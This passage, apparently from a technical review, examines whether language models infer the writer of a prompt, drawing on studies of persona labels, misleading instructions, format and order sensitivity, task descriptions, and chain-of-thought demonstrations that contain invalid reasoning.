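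Joshi and colleagues also controlled the training data in an experiment, training a small transformer on equations labelled with the name of the agent that wrote them. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, the true meaning might be addition and the false one subtraction, so 3 and 2 would give either 5 or 1. In one version of the data, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In another, each agent was truthful about some operators and not others, with little overlap between agents.

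The model had seen an agent's equations for three operators and had to predict the agent's equations for a fourth. When the training data included consistently truthful agents, the model predicted that a truthful agent would stay truthful and an untruthful one would stay untruthful. Without such agents, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful agent, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

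A model can generalise from one of a writer's traits to another only if the two occur together in the training data. For example, whether it should predict that a pupil who forgets to carry when adding will also misspell words depends on whether the pupils in its training data did both.

In this experiment, the model also seems to compute both the true and the false result and then choose between them, as a predictor that keeps several hypotheses about the writer would. Just before the model wrote its answer, probes could read both results from its activations with accuracies between 79% and 100%, whichever kind of agent had written the equation. For the result of an unrelated operation, accuracy was below 50%. However, every equation included its author's name, so the model never had to infer the author from the text alone.

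### Naming an expert

If a model can imitate a particular kind of writer, an obvious way to get better answers is to ask it to imitate a good one. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer in an assigned persona, with no demonstrations. They tested Vicuna-13B, a post-trained model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It did best when asked to answer as an expert in the question's subject, worse as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated field.

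The persona's age also affected performance. ChatGPT described types of car in the voices of people of different ages, and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify cars in photographs. The classifier got about 4% right with descriptions in a two-year-old's voice and 55% with those in a twenty-year-old's. In a game with two slot machines, Vicuna explored less and earned more as the age of its persona rose to 20, but ages above 20 made no significant difference. This roughly matches findings on real children and adults.

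These results show that a label can change a model's behaviour, but they only compare personas with each other. Even the neutral condition on MMLU used personas, such as "student" and "average person". An expert persona could score higher than "average person" because the expert label raises accuracy or because the "average person" label lowers it.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included the missing comparison with no persona. They tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine post-trained models from four families. None of the roles was significantly better than no role, and some were worse. Two of the Qwen2.5 models were insensitive to all 162 roles. Roles that matched the question's subject did better than other roles, as Salewski and colleagues had found, but the difference was small.

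Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question in hindsight would raise accuracy significantly. Chance alone could produce such a gain. If the answers to a hard question vary at random from role to role, at least one of 162 roles will nearly always give the right answer. Their methods for choosing a role in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

Labels have some effect on what models write. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024), answers varied more across 162 personas than across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", in all seven models and on all five sets of questions. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often improved it or made no difference, and occasionally lowered it. It also reports that irrelevant details, such as a name or a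 colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models.

The harm from irrelevant details is hard to explain on the Bayesian account. A writer's favourite colour is no evidence of how much chemistry they know, so an ideal predictor should ignore it. One possible explanation is that texts which mention such details are mostly fiction or chat, where the chemistry is worse, but this needs evidence about the training data.

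A more recent study suggests that a model's own style remains recognisable when it plays a persona. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran simulated social networks in which five different models played many characters, each with a biography and up to five sample posts. From the wording of a post, a classifier could identify the underlying model with 92% accuracy and the character with 33%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because there were far more characters than models. The characters did affect the wording, since 33% was 14 times what guessing would achieve, but the model's habits were much easier to recognise. The study didn't test factual accuracy.

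### Why a label may be weak evidence

The Bayesian explanation for these disappointing results is that the word "expert" is only weak evidence that the answer will be correct. People who call themselves experts online are not always right, and real experts usually answer the question without mentioning their expertise.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of writer, a skilled one who answers 90% of questions correctly and an unskilled one who answers 50% correctly. With no other evidence, a predictor that averages over them gives the right answer a probability of 0.70. If the label "expert" is 1.5 times as likely to appear with a skilled writer as with an unskilled one, seeing it raises the probability that the writer is skilled from 0.50 to 0.60, and the probability of a right answer to 0.74. Five correct answers to hard questions are much stronger evidence. Each is 1.8 times as likely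 to come from a skilled writer (0.9/0.5), so without the label, the five together raise the odds that the writer is skilled from even to about 19 to 1, and the probability of a right answer to 0.88.

Telling a post-trained model to be an expert may also help little because developers train assistants to give correct answers, so the model may already write as competently as it can. A label for an incompetent writer can change its performance more. The same asymmetry appears in chess, where the skill vector raised the larger network's win rate from the normal start by less than three points but could lower it by 58.

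Both replies are plausible but also convenient. To be more than excuses, they have to predict something that could turn out false.

If "You are an expert" fails because it is weak evidence about the writer, stronger evidence should work. Researchers could test this with a model and a set of questions on which the label has no effect, replacing the label with demonstrations from other subjects. One version would give an expert's answers and the other would include an amateur's mistakes, with the same questions, layout and length. If the model has the knowledge, it should be more accurate with the expert's answers, and the difference should grow with the number of demonstrations. If twenty excellent answers did no better than twenty poor ones, weak evidence could no longer explain why the label fails.

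The Codex experiment has nearly this design, and its result supports the reply. The Professor Smith prompt also includes examples of the professor's answers, not just a label. But TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model gives the true answer rather than a popular mistake, while many MMLU questions require knowledge the model may not have, so success on TruthfulQA doesn't tell us much about success on MMLU.

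If researchers could train a probe on the model's activations to measure a writer's apparent competence, as Karvonen did for chess, they could also test whether the word "expert" changes the probe's reading. No change would confirm that the label is weak evidence. Another possible result is that the reading rises to the level of real expert text, but accuracy stays the same on questions the model can answer after some other prompt. That would count against the account, because the model would have inferred a skilled writer without writing like one, contrary to Andreas's second claim.

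### The Assistant as a strong prior

Nearly all the persona studies used post-trained models. Post-training gives a model a default character, usually called the Assistant, which biases its inference about who is writing. In one experiment, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) measures how a model set to this character responds to text written by another character.

G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer the same question, about looking at the stars at night, as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. He then ran each answer through the model again, once with the original role prompt and once with a prompt that described a helpful assistant. At each token he recorded the surprise, measured by the same logarithmic penalty as in the coin game. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high with the assistant prompt as with the role prompt.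 By the 80th token, the gap was much smaller.

This is roughly how a Bayesian predictor with a strong prior should behave. If it starts 99.9% sure that the Assistant is writing, and each token of pirate talk provides 0.5 nats of evidence for the pirate, it would take 14 tokens to make the two hypotheses equally likely. After that, the pirate's next words would be much less surprising.

G. himself calls the Bayesian reading speculative, and the experiment can't establish it. Any predictor that picks up on repeated vocabulary would also give a pirate's second "arr" a higher probability than the first. The measure averages over all the tokens so far, so an early burst of surprise fades from it slowly whatever happens later. The total extra surprise would be more informative, because for an ideal predictor it has to level off. As in the carry-dropping example, the prior limits it, here to 6.9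 nats for a prior of one in a thousand. If the average gap fell from 1 nat over 20 tokens to 0.5 nats over 80, surprise would appear to fade, but the total would have doubled from 20 to 40 nats. It is also unclear how much of the surprise comes from post-training, since the prompt itself described the model as an assistant.

The main experiment in the same paper gives another reason to think the Assistant has a special status. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles in 22 roles, then judged, in each role and as the Assistant, whether it had written a given summary. As the Assistant, it readily claimed a librarian's summaries but hardly ever a pirate's. The judgements between the more colourful roles were oddly lopsided. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with probability only 0.30.

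A natural Bayesian test would compare how well the current role and the true author each predict the text. For the colourful roles, that comparison did not predict the model's claims. Comparing the current role with the Assistant worked much better, regardless of who wrote the text. G. suggests that the model can easily evaluate only two hypotheses, its current role and the Assistant. If he is right, the model infers the writer from a very short list, and some of its mistakes happen because the list is so short. The evidence is correlational and covers a single model.

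A post-trained model's inferences about the writer are therefore biased toward the Assistant. If the model ignores a cue about the writer, the cue may have been too weak to overcome that bias, so the result is little evidence about whether the model infers writers at all. A role prompt is also an instruction, so a model that talks like a pirate when told to may be following the instruction without inferring anything about the writer.

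In a base model's prompt, the demonstrations and the continuation usually appear to have the same writer, so careless examples predict a careless answer. In a chat, the user writes the demonstrations and the Assistant writes the answer, so a model could conclude that the user is bad at arithmetic and still give the right sum, as a good tutor would. Researchers could test this by presenting the same faulty examples either as the user's work or as the Assistant's own earlier answers. If the model infers who wrote the examples, it should repeat the errors more often when they are attributed to the Assistant.

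## Misleading instructions, formatting and the order of examples

In experiments on earlier models, an instruction for the wrong task often didn't ruin the answers, while a new layout or a new order of the same examples often changed them. A model that takes prompts literally should do the opposite, especially with explicit instructions, which leave little to infer.

### Instructions for the wrong task

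Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models pairs of sentences and tested whether the models could tell if the second followed from the first. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for the pairs, and the model usually had to answer "yes" or "no". Some templates contained the right question ("Are we justified in saying that...?"). Misleading ones contained a different question, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant ones contained an unrelated remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for stock, and null templates added no words.

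With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 was about equally accurate whether the prompt included the right question, a misleading one or an irrelevant remark. Only the null templates were clearly worse, with accuracy below 50%. Smaller models also did as well with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions, but they were fine-tuned on their examples, so those results don't concern in-context learning.

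T0++ is an 11-billion-weight model that its developers had post-trained on a large collection of tasks with written prompts. Without any examples in the prompt, it scored 78% when the template used the words "Are we justified in saying" before the second sentence, and also 78% with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the template included a remark about how annoying inflections are.

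This is evidence against the literal reading, but only the GPT-3 result clearly fits the view that prompting is inference. If the instruction asks about grammar but half of the 16 demonstrations have the label "no", each "no" after a grammatical sentence is evidence that the task is entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), just as each flipped label was evidence for a reversed rule. Eight such labels would easily outweigh the instruction, so an ideal predictor would disregard it too.

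T0++ had no demonstrations to correct the instruction. In ordinary text, an answer about grammar usually follows a question about grammar, so a good predictor should have answered about grammar. Perhaps two related sentences and a yes-or-no question suggested entailment strongly enough to outweigh the wording. The model might also have relied on a shortcut, such as whether the two sentences shared words. Webson and Pavlick doubt that shortcuts fully explain the result, because their models did reasonably well on a dataset designed to expose them.

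T0++ still did significantly better on average with proper instructions than with any other category of template. Punctuation also had a large effect in irrelevant templates. In the template with the remark about bonito flakes, the second sentence was in quotation marks and followed by a question mark, which may be why the template worked better than no text. The answer words mattered even more. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, ALBERT, a model with 235 million weights, was 22 points less accurate when "no" meant that the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" meant that it didn't.

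More recent models can also cope with meaningless instructions if they have enough demonstrations. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) replaced task descriptions with random words and gave four models, including GPT-4o, up to 100 demonstrations. The nine tasks used artificial data. In one, the model had to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an even number of 0s. Accuracy with random words started very low, sometimes at zero, but as demonstrations were added it rose faster than accuracy with real descriptions and eventually came close to or matched it.

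We would expect this if the instruction and each demonstration all count as pieces of evidence, as in the analysis by Tong and colleagues. But the match is rough, since the standard deviations were around 20 points. The meaningful description still helped when there were few demonstrations. Averaged over all the numbers of demonstrations, GPT-4o scored 56% with it and 43% with random words. De Wynter also counted wrongly formatted answers as errors. Guessing would get about half the yes-or-no questions right, so a score near zero must come mostly from bad formatting. Part of the rapid improvement may therefore be the model learning how to format its answer.

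### When a format is evidence

A template can be evidence about where a text comes from. In Python documentation, the marker ">>>" often introduces a command, with its output on the next line. The output is usually correct because somebody ran the command. Without the marker, a list of numbers followed by a sorted list could come from anywhere, including a beginner's homework, which may contain mistakes.

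Suppose that 10% of such texts are documentation, and that the sorted list is correct in 98% of documentation and 60% of other texts. Without further evidence, the probability of a correct list is 0.64. If ">>>" is 50 times as common in documentation as elsewhere, seeing it raises the probability of documentation to 0.85, and therefore that of a correct list to 0.92, even though the marker contains no information about how to sort.

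An informal test of GPT-3 found an effect like this. The model sorted 28% of five-number lists correctly after a plain description and 50% after ten demonstrations. It sorted 76% correctly with no demonstrations when the prompt was written in the style of Python documentation. *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task* (Aivean, 2021) used a prompt of this kind with Codex. The prompt explained that list.sort() puts the smallest integer first and the largest last, which a model that can sort at all has presumably already learned.

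A later test with another OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did not reproduce the advantage of documentation style. That model sorted five-number lists well with any prompt. On ten-number lists, it scored about 60% with either prompt without demonstrations and about 25% with 32 demonstrations. So demonstrations can hurt performance, but the documentation result may be specific to one model.

Layout also mattered in the French translation test in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, in which a bare prompt beat ten demonstrations in the original GPT-3 style. Ten demonstrations in the bare layout scored 33.4, almost the same as the bare prompt alone, so most of the difference came from the layout rather than the examples. They also avoided the drop in score that a single demonstration had caused, perhaps because ten unrelated pairs look like a list of translations rather than the start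 of a story.

Because of this ambiguity, Reynolds and McDonell argue that a prompt should be inconsistent with the continuations its writer doesn't want, as well as consistent with the one they do.

### Formats that should make no difference

Models also react to formats that carry almost no information, which is a problem for the inference account. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering in few-shot prompts for 53 tasks, while keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed. In one task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. In another, writing "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals raised it from 61.4% to 71.4%.

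These examples were selected, but in a random sample of single changes, about 11% altered accuracy by at least five points. When Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats for each task, the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 points, though it exceeded 70 for several tasks. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more demonstrations and post-training did not eliminate this sensitivity to format.

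Inferring the source can't explain the extreme cases. If a colon is 1.2 times as common in documentation as elsewhere, it only raises the probability of a correct list in the sorting example from 0.638 to 0.645. The task with 4.3% accuracy has four possible labels, so random guessing would get 25% right. The model must have systematically picked wrong labels, and it is hard to think of a writer who uses colons and would do that.

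Accuracy may exaggerate the change in a model's probabilities. If a model gives the right label 40% and a wrong one 38% on most questions, moving two points of probability from the right label to the wrong one reverses its answers to those questions. A small bias could therefore cause a large drop in accuracy, which is a good reason to measure probabilities as well, but this doesn't explain why a colon would introduce the bias.

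Another reply is that the model has learned a poor prior for unusual layouts. Few-shot prompts are odd documents, and training may leave a model's behaviour on them largely to chance. But if the effect came from how formats are used on the web, mostly the same formats should work well for models trained on similar text. Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models. When they changed formats step by step, two successive changes moved accuracy in the same direction no more often than expected by chance. A classifier could identify the format from LLaMA-2-7B's activations with at least 98% accuracy, so the activations encode the format, but this result reveals little about how the model uses it.

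Newer models are still strongly affected by wording. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) asked models to predict the next number in a list, given a sentence about the list's average. With one number in the list and a precisely worded sentence, Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, gave the stated average a weight of 0.34, when the best weight was 0.5. With wordings such as "Mean: 510 ± 60", it repeated the stated average regardless of the number in the list. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because the shorter wordings are less explicit about what the second figure means.

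### The order of the same examples

Bayes' rule makes a clear prediction about order when the examples are independent given the task. The posterior is then

P(θ | x₁, ..., xₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × ... × P(xₙ | θ),

and a product is the same in any order. In the coin game, the ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails. Real documents can depend on order a little, as the artificial ones built by Xie and colleagues do, but reordering a set of film reviews shouldn't matter much.

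*Order Matters* (2025) describes work by Zhao and colleagues in which reordering the examples in a prompt changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. It also describes work by Lu and colleagues in which some orders came close to the best published results and others left accuracy near chance.

Some of this may come from a bias towards labels that are frequent or recent in the prompt. Favouring frequent labels can be rational. If three of four demonstrations are positive and the predictor has no other information about how common positive reviews are, it should favour "positive" for the next one, just as the coin predictor should favour heads after three heads and one tail. Favouring the latest label is harder to justify when the examples are in random order, although neighbouring items in real documents often resemble each other.

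This kind of bias is fairly easy to correct. Suppose the content of a review favours "positive" by 60 to 40, but two negative examples at the end of the prompt triple the model's weight on "negative". The model then gives "positive" a probability of 0.33 and "negative" 0.67. To measure the bias, a researcher replaces the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and finds probabilities of 0.25 for "positive" and 0.75 for "negative". Dividing 0.33 by 0.25 and 0.67 by 0.75, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, restores the original 60 to 40.

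In *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021), GPT-3 sorted news articles by topic after seeing four demonstrations. Calibration raised its average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and reduced the standard deviation from 10.9 points to 1.3. The model had evidently recognised the task better than its uncorrected answers suggested, though an ideal predictor wouldn't have needed the correction. Calibration doesn't always help. On the sentence pairs that Webson and Pavlick used, GPT-3 with one demonstration scored 62.9% before calibration and 62.8% after.

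Defenders of the inference account can also say that a network only approximates Bayes' rule, and does so worse for some orders of examples than for others. That is surely true, but it fits any pattern of errors equally well, so it would be useful only if it predicted which orders a model handles badly.

It is less clear how much order matters in later models. De Wynter shuffled the same demonstrations, with up to 100 in the prompt, and found only small changes in average accuracy. But large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Order Matters* found that strong examples often gave weak results in a poor order, and that no order was reliably good.

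### How much a description is worth

The literal reading is more plausible for today's assistants, because developers reward them for following instructions. The most broadly post-trained model that Webson and Pavlick tested was the only one that distinguished proper instructions from every kind of bad one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most of the text in today's prompts describes a task instead of demonstrating it. A system prompt or a set of instructions for an agent may contain no examples.

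Nguyen and colleagues treat such a description as a prior. Its specificity is how much it narrows down the task, and its reliability, p, is the probability that it is about the right task. Taking a prompt literally amounts to assuming that p = 1. The researchers measure a description's value by the number of demonstrations it replaces. If a model with a description and two demonstrations makes errors as large as it would with twelve demonstrations alone, the description is worth ten demonstrations.

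For linear regression, they can calculate this value exactly. Suppose a task has d coefficients and the description gives each with precision c, where precision is one divided by the variance and the noise in each example has variance 1. The expected squared error from the description alone is d/c. If little is known about the task in advance, the error from t demonstrations alone is d/(t − d − 1). The two are equal when

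t = c + d + 1.

With five coefficients and a precision of 100, a reliable description is therefore worth 106 demonstrations.

A small chance that the description is wrong removes most of this value. Without demonstrations, the predictor can't check whether the description applies, so the best it can do is multiply the coefficients the description suggests by p, the probability that the description is right. Its error is then at least 1 − p² times that of a predictor that knows nothing. Demonstrations alone reach the same error once they have determined a fraction p² of the d coefficients, which takes about p²d demonstrations. With p = 0.9 and five coefficients, the description is therefore worth no more than about four demonstrations, however specific it is. Adding demonstrations restores much of its value because they show whether it fits. In a version with moderate prior knowledge, the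 same description was worth 4.7 demonstrations at the start and 83.5 after 100 demonstrations.

Transformers that Nguyen and colleagues trained on such problems came close to the ideal when the test matched their training. But networks trained only on correct descriptions learned to rely on them, and continued to do so when one in ten was wrong. From the sixth demonstration onwards, these networks did worse with the descriptions than without them.

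The tests on language models used the number lists. For example, a prompt states that the numbers vary around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60, and that this mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. It then lists 548 and 431. The description counts as 60²/30² = 4 demonstrations, so the best prediction is

(4 × 510 + 548 + 431) / 6 = 503.

With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 30, the description counts as 36 demonstrations. The table gives the description's median value in that case over prompts with one, two and four numbers. The last two columns are for prompts with a warning that the description has a 10% chance of being wrong, when 10% of the descriptions are wrong.

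| Predictor | Reliable, without reasoning | Reliable, with reasoning | 10% wrong, without reasoning | 10% wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |

Reasoning here means the model could write out intermediate steps before answering. The three models that matched the ideal also used the stated precision. When the prompt gave the same descriptions a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, the ideal value fell to 13.7 and the models' values fell to between 11 and 14.

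These results support the literal reading at least as much as the inference account. The prompt states every probability, so a model that can reason can take them at face value and calculate the weighted average. The claim that next-token prediction itself amounts to inference is about how models answer without written steps, and the models fell far short when they answered that way.

### Descriptions of the wrong task

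When Nguyen and colleagues gave models a description of an unrelated list without any warning, the models did worse than with no description. Six open models without reasoning relied on the description less than a predictor that relied fully on it, which limited their errors. After four numbers, their typical errors were between 35 and 64, compared with 124 for the predictor.

T0++ had done far better with a question about grammar, but the two cases aren't really comparable, because it could recognise entailment from the sentences themselves. A model can't learn a hidden average from training, so it has only the description and the numbers to work from.

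With a warning, a predictor should keep the description when the numbers fit it and drop it when they don't. This accounts for nearly all of the ideal value of 5.0 in the table. A predictor that sticks to the stated 90% regardless of the numbers gets only 0.3. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 came close to the ideal, but without reasoning they did little better than this fixed predictor.

Their success depended on the details in the warning, which specified that if the description was wrong, the mean was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. Another version of the prompt gave the description a 50% chance of being wrong but described the mean only as "unknown" in that case. With this version, GPT-6 Sol mostly kept its trust in the description at 50% regardless of the numbers, even with reasoning. On a scale where 0 means no adjustment to the evidence and 1 means the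 ideal amount, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.96 when the prompt specified the possible means and their probabilities.

The model's failure is partly understandable. To judge whether the numbers contradict a description, a Bayesian needs to know how likely the numbers would be if the description were wrong, and "unknown" doesn't specify that. Ordinary instructions never include this likelihood, so a model has to rely on its own prior.

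Nguyen and colleagues also tried descriptions that contained no statistics. Models had to infer which of 60 rules an organisation used to sort messages into two folders. Each rule depended on two of six properties, such as whether a message asked for a payment or concerned travel. A note might say that messages in folder A must request a payment and that travel was the other property, which left two possible rules. After two sorted messages, this note helped an ideal predictor as much as 11.4 demonstrations would have. The equivalent was 9.9 demonstrations for Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning.

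In one condition, the note had a 50% chance of describing an unrelated rule. Nguyen and colleagues looked at cases where updating that chance based on the sorted messages gave a clearly different prediction from keeping it at 50%. With four sorted messages, 99% of Haiku's predictions and 87% of GPT-6 Sol's were closer to the updated prediction. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's share was 45%. So the ability to discount a wrong description extends beyond arithmetic, though the prompt still stated the possible rules and the chance of error.

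Vaguer wording can undo the benefit of reasoning. When a prompt described the average of a list as "about" some number, "give or take" another, Haiku 5.5 with reasoning enabled often just repeated the first number. In one condition with four numbers to learn from, it gave the description a weight of 0.72, compared with a correct weight of 0.20 under the precise wording.

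## Chain-of-thought prompts whose reasoning is wrong

In one multiple-choice question, a car makes a journey in 20 hours at 60 km/h, and the task is to find how much faster it must go to make the journey in 10. It must go at 120 km/h, an increase of 60, but 60 wasn't among the options. A version of GPT-3 wrote that the car would need to go six times as fast, at 360 km/h, an increase of 300. It then chose the option for 120.

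This solution and another, about two people's money, became demonstrations in a few-shot prompt. In the second problem, Mark would have 75 rupees if John gave him half of his money, and John would have 75 if Mark gave him a third of his. John has 60 rupees, which was one of the options. The model calculated 100 instead, wrote that 100 was an option when it wasn't, and finally chose 26.

Prompts whose examples contained wrong reasoning did about as well as prompts that people had written carefully, even though such examples, taken literally, should teach a model to reason badly.

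The demonstrations came from Auto-CoT, a method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* to save people from writing chains of thought by hand. Auto-CoT groups similar questions in a dataset and takes a typical question from each group. It adds "Let's think step by step" to the question and uses the model's solution as a demonstration, without checking whether it is right. The method only skips long questions and long solutions, and on most arithmetic datasets it also requires the final answer to appear in the working. The car question comes from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where this last rule didn't apply because the answers are letters.

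On AQuA, Auto-CoT scored 36.5%, hand-written demonstrations 35.8%, and the step-by-step phrase without any demonstrations 33.5%. The dataset has only 254 questions, so Auto-CoT's lead over the hand-written prompt is about two questions, which is not evidence that bad reasoning works better than good reasoning. The result is also less surprising than the car example suggests, because on average only one of the four AQuA demonstrations had faulty reasoning. Across ten datasets, Auto-CoT matched or slightly beat the hand-written prompts, and on seven of those datasets fewer than 20% of its demonstrations were wrong.

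### When models copy the mistakes

Wrong demonstrations do more harm when they are all wrong in the same way. Zhang and colleagues prompted the model with only the step-by-step phrase on 600 arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith dataset, and it got 128 of them wrong. They then tried these 128 again with eight demonstrations that the model had written. The model still failed on 25.8% of them when they picked the demonstrations at random, and on 46.9% when they picked demonstrations whose questions were most similar to the new one.

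One of the questions the model got wrong was about a chef who has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each. It asks how long the rest will take, and the correct answer is 63 minutes. The similar demonstrations were also about chefs and potatoes, and their solutions were attempts to calculate the time for all the potatoes instead of the rest. The model made the same mistake and answered 135. With random demonstrations, it answered 63.

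The repeated mistake must be causing the worse results, as with the systematic errors in the wrong sums, because similarity alone doesn't explain them. On two datasets with human-written chains, similar questions gave better results than random ones. Task learning and pattern copying also predict that the model will copy the chef, so this result doesn't favour inference over them.

Zhang and colleagues also took the hand-written demonstrations for MultiArith and shuffled one part at a time. Accuracy was 91.7% with the demonstrations intact, 73.8% with the questions shuffled, 43.8% with the reasoning shuffled, and 17.0% with the final answers shuffled. The last is below the 22.7% that the model scored with no demonstrations and no request for reasoning. Gwern was trying to explain the opposite result, in which demonstrations with shuffled answers beat no demonstrations.

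Shuffled answers may do so much harm because every demonstration then pairs a sound solution with an unrelated final number. A model that infers what kind of text this is should also finish with an unrelated number.

### Invalid reasoning with correct answers

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wrote bad reasoning on purpose. They took eight demonstrations for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that usually need several steps, and replaced the logic in all of them. Here is one of the eight, in shortened form:

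```
Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42.
They eat 35. How many are left?

Valid:    32 + 42 = 74 in total. 74 - 35 = 39.
          The answer is 39.

Invalid:  Her sister has 42 - 32 = 10 more than Leah.
          10 + 35 = 45, and 45 - 6 = 39.
          The answer is 39.
```

The 6 comes from nowhere, and the difference between the sisters is no help with the question.

They also damaged the reasoning in two other ways. In one, they scrambled the order, so that results appeared before the numbers they depended on. In the other, they used working from a different problem with different numbers. For example, the question about chocolates was followed by a solution about how much longer Patricia's hair has to grow. The table gives the accuracy of four models on GSM8K.

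| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Steps out of order | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Irrelevant steps | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

The main experiments used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. The original GPT-3 gained little from chains of thought, so it was unsuitable for this test. PaLM, a Google base model, shows much the same pattern, so post-training can't be the whole explanation. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after post-training that included this kind of task with written reasoning, and the content of the demonstrations made little difference to its performance.

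When text-davinci-002 reached a correct answer after invalid demonstrations, its own working was nearly always valid. On average, its working included 39.8% of the intermediate numbers in the official solution after invalid demonstrations and 43.9% after valid ones. These results don't show whether the model used its working to reach the answer. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining two facts, the model scored 45.2 with valid reasoning in the demonstrations, 39.4 with invalid reasoning and 20.6 with none.

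Wang and colleagues emphasise that invalid reasoning preserves more than 80% of the performance. That is true of the score, but the fairer comparison is with the improvement over answers alone, and text-davinci-002 kept 73% of that. The researchers also doubt that the two prompts differ systematically, but their results show that they do. On 196 of the 800 questions, exactly one of the prompts led to the right answer. The valid prompt did so on 134 of these and the invalid one on 62. Chance would almost never produce so uneven a split, so the nine-point difference is real, though smaller than most people would have guessed.

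The model did copy the other two faults. In a sample of 20 outputs after irrelevant demonstrations, 15 had irrelevant working, often about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses. Scrambling only the wording made 14 of 20 outputs incoherent. The irrelevant demonstrations also had changed numbers, which led to wrong answers. When the demonstrations kept Patricia's hair but used the original numbers and the right answer, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 32.8%.

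One possible reason a model copies irrelevance and disorder but not bad logic is that irrelevant demonstrations all go wrong in the same way, while each invalid one has its own gap. In all the invalid ones, the writer apparently knew the answer and made up sums to reach it. To continue in that style, a model would have to know the answer before it wrote the working, and text-davinci-002 was right only 15.4% of the time without working.

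An ideal predictor would still have written some arbitrary sums, even if they led to a wrong final number. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that if the task was to produce invalid reasoning, the model failed to recognise it. They worry that models may rely so much on what they learned in training that they miss what a prompt specifies.

### Harder tasks, and numbers replaced by letters

Critics objected that these results covered only a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. For each task they wrote three demonstrations with invalid reasoning and correct answers. One changes "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. On average, invalid reasoning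 did nearly as well as valid reasoning and better than answers alone.

The average combines very different results across tasks, and no type of prompt was best on every task. Schaeffer and colleagues had the resources to test only one model, Codex. In an earlier experiment, Codex models wrote worse code after buggy examples, so the small effect here is a little surprising. However, these demonstrations all end with the correct answer, whereas a buggy function gives wrong results.

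While preparing the valid prompts, they found that published prompts for at least three of the tasks already contained errors. In a multiplication problem, −41 became −61 without explanation, and the solution then gave −61 × −3 as 123. The correct product is 183, but 123 is the right answer to the original problem, since −41 × −3 is 123. The people who wrote the prompts confirmed all three errors. Researchers had been using these prompts as examples of good reasoning, and evidently the errors hadn't hurt the results enough for anyone to notice.

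*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) divided chains of thought into symbols (such as numbers, dates or names), patterns (such as equations) and the remaining text. It then changed one of these at a time and tested the resulting prompts, mainly on a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights. The table shows the results of changing the symbols while keeping the form of the reasoning. Some prompts replaced the symbols with placeholders, so that Shawn starts with α toys, gets λ more and ends up with π. Others used unusual values, such as decimals for toys and dates after the year 3000.

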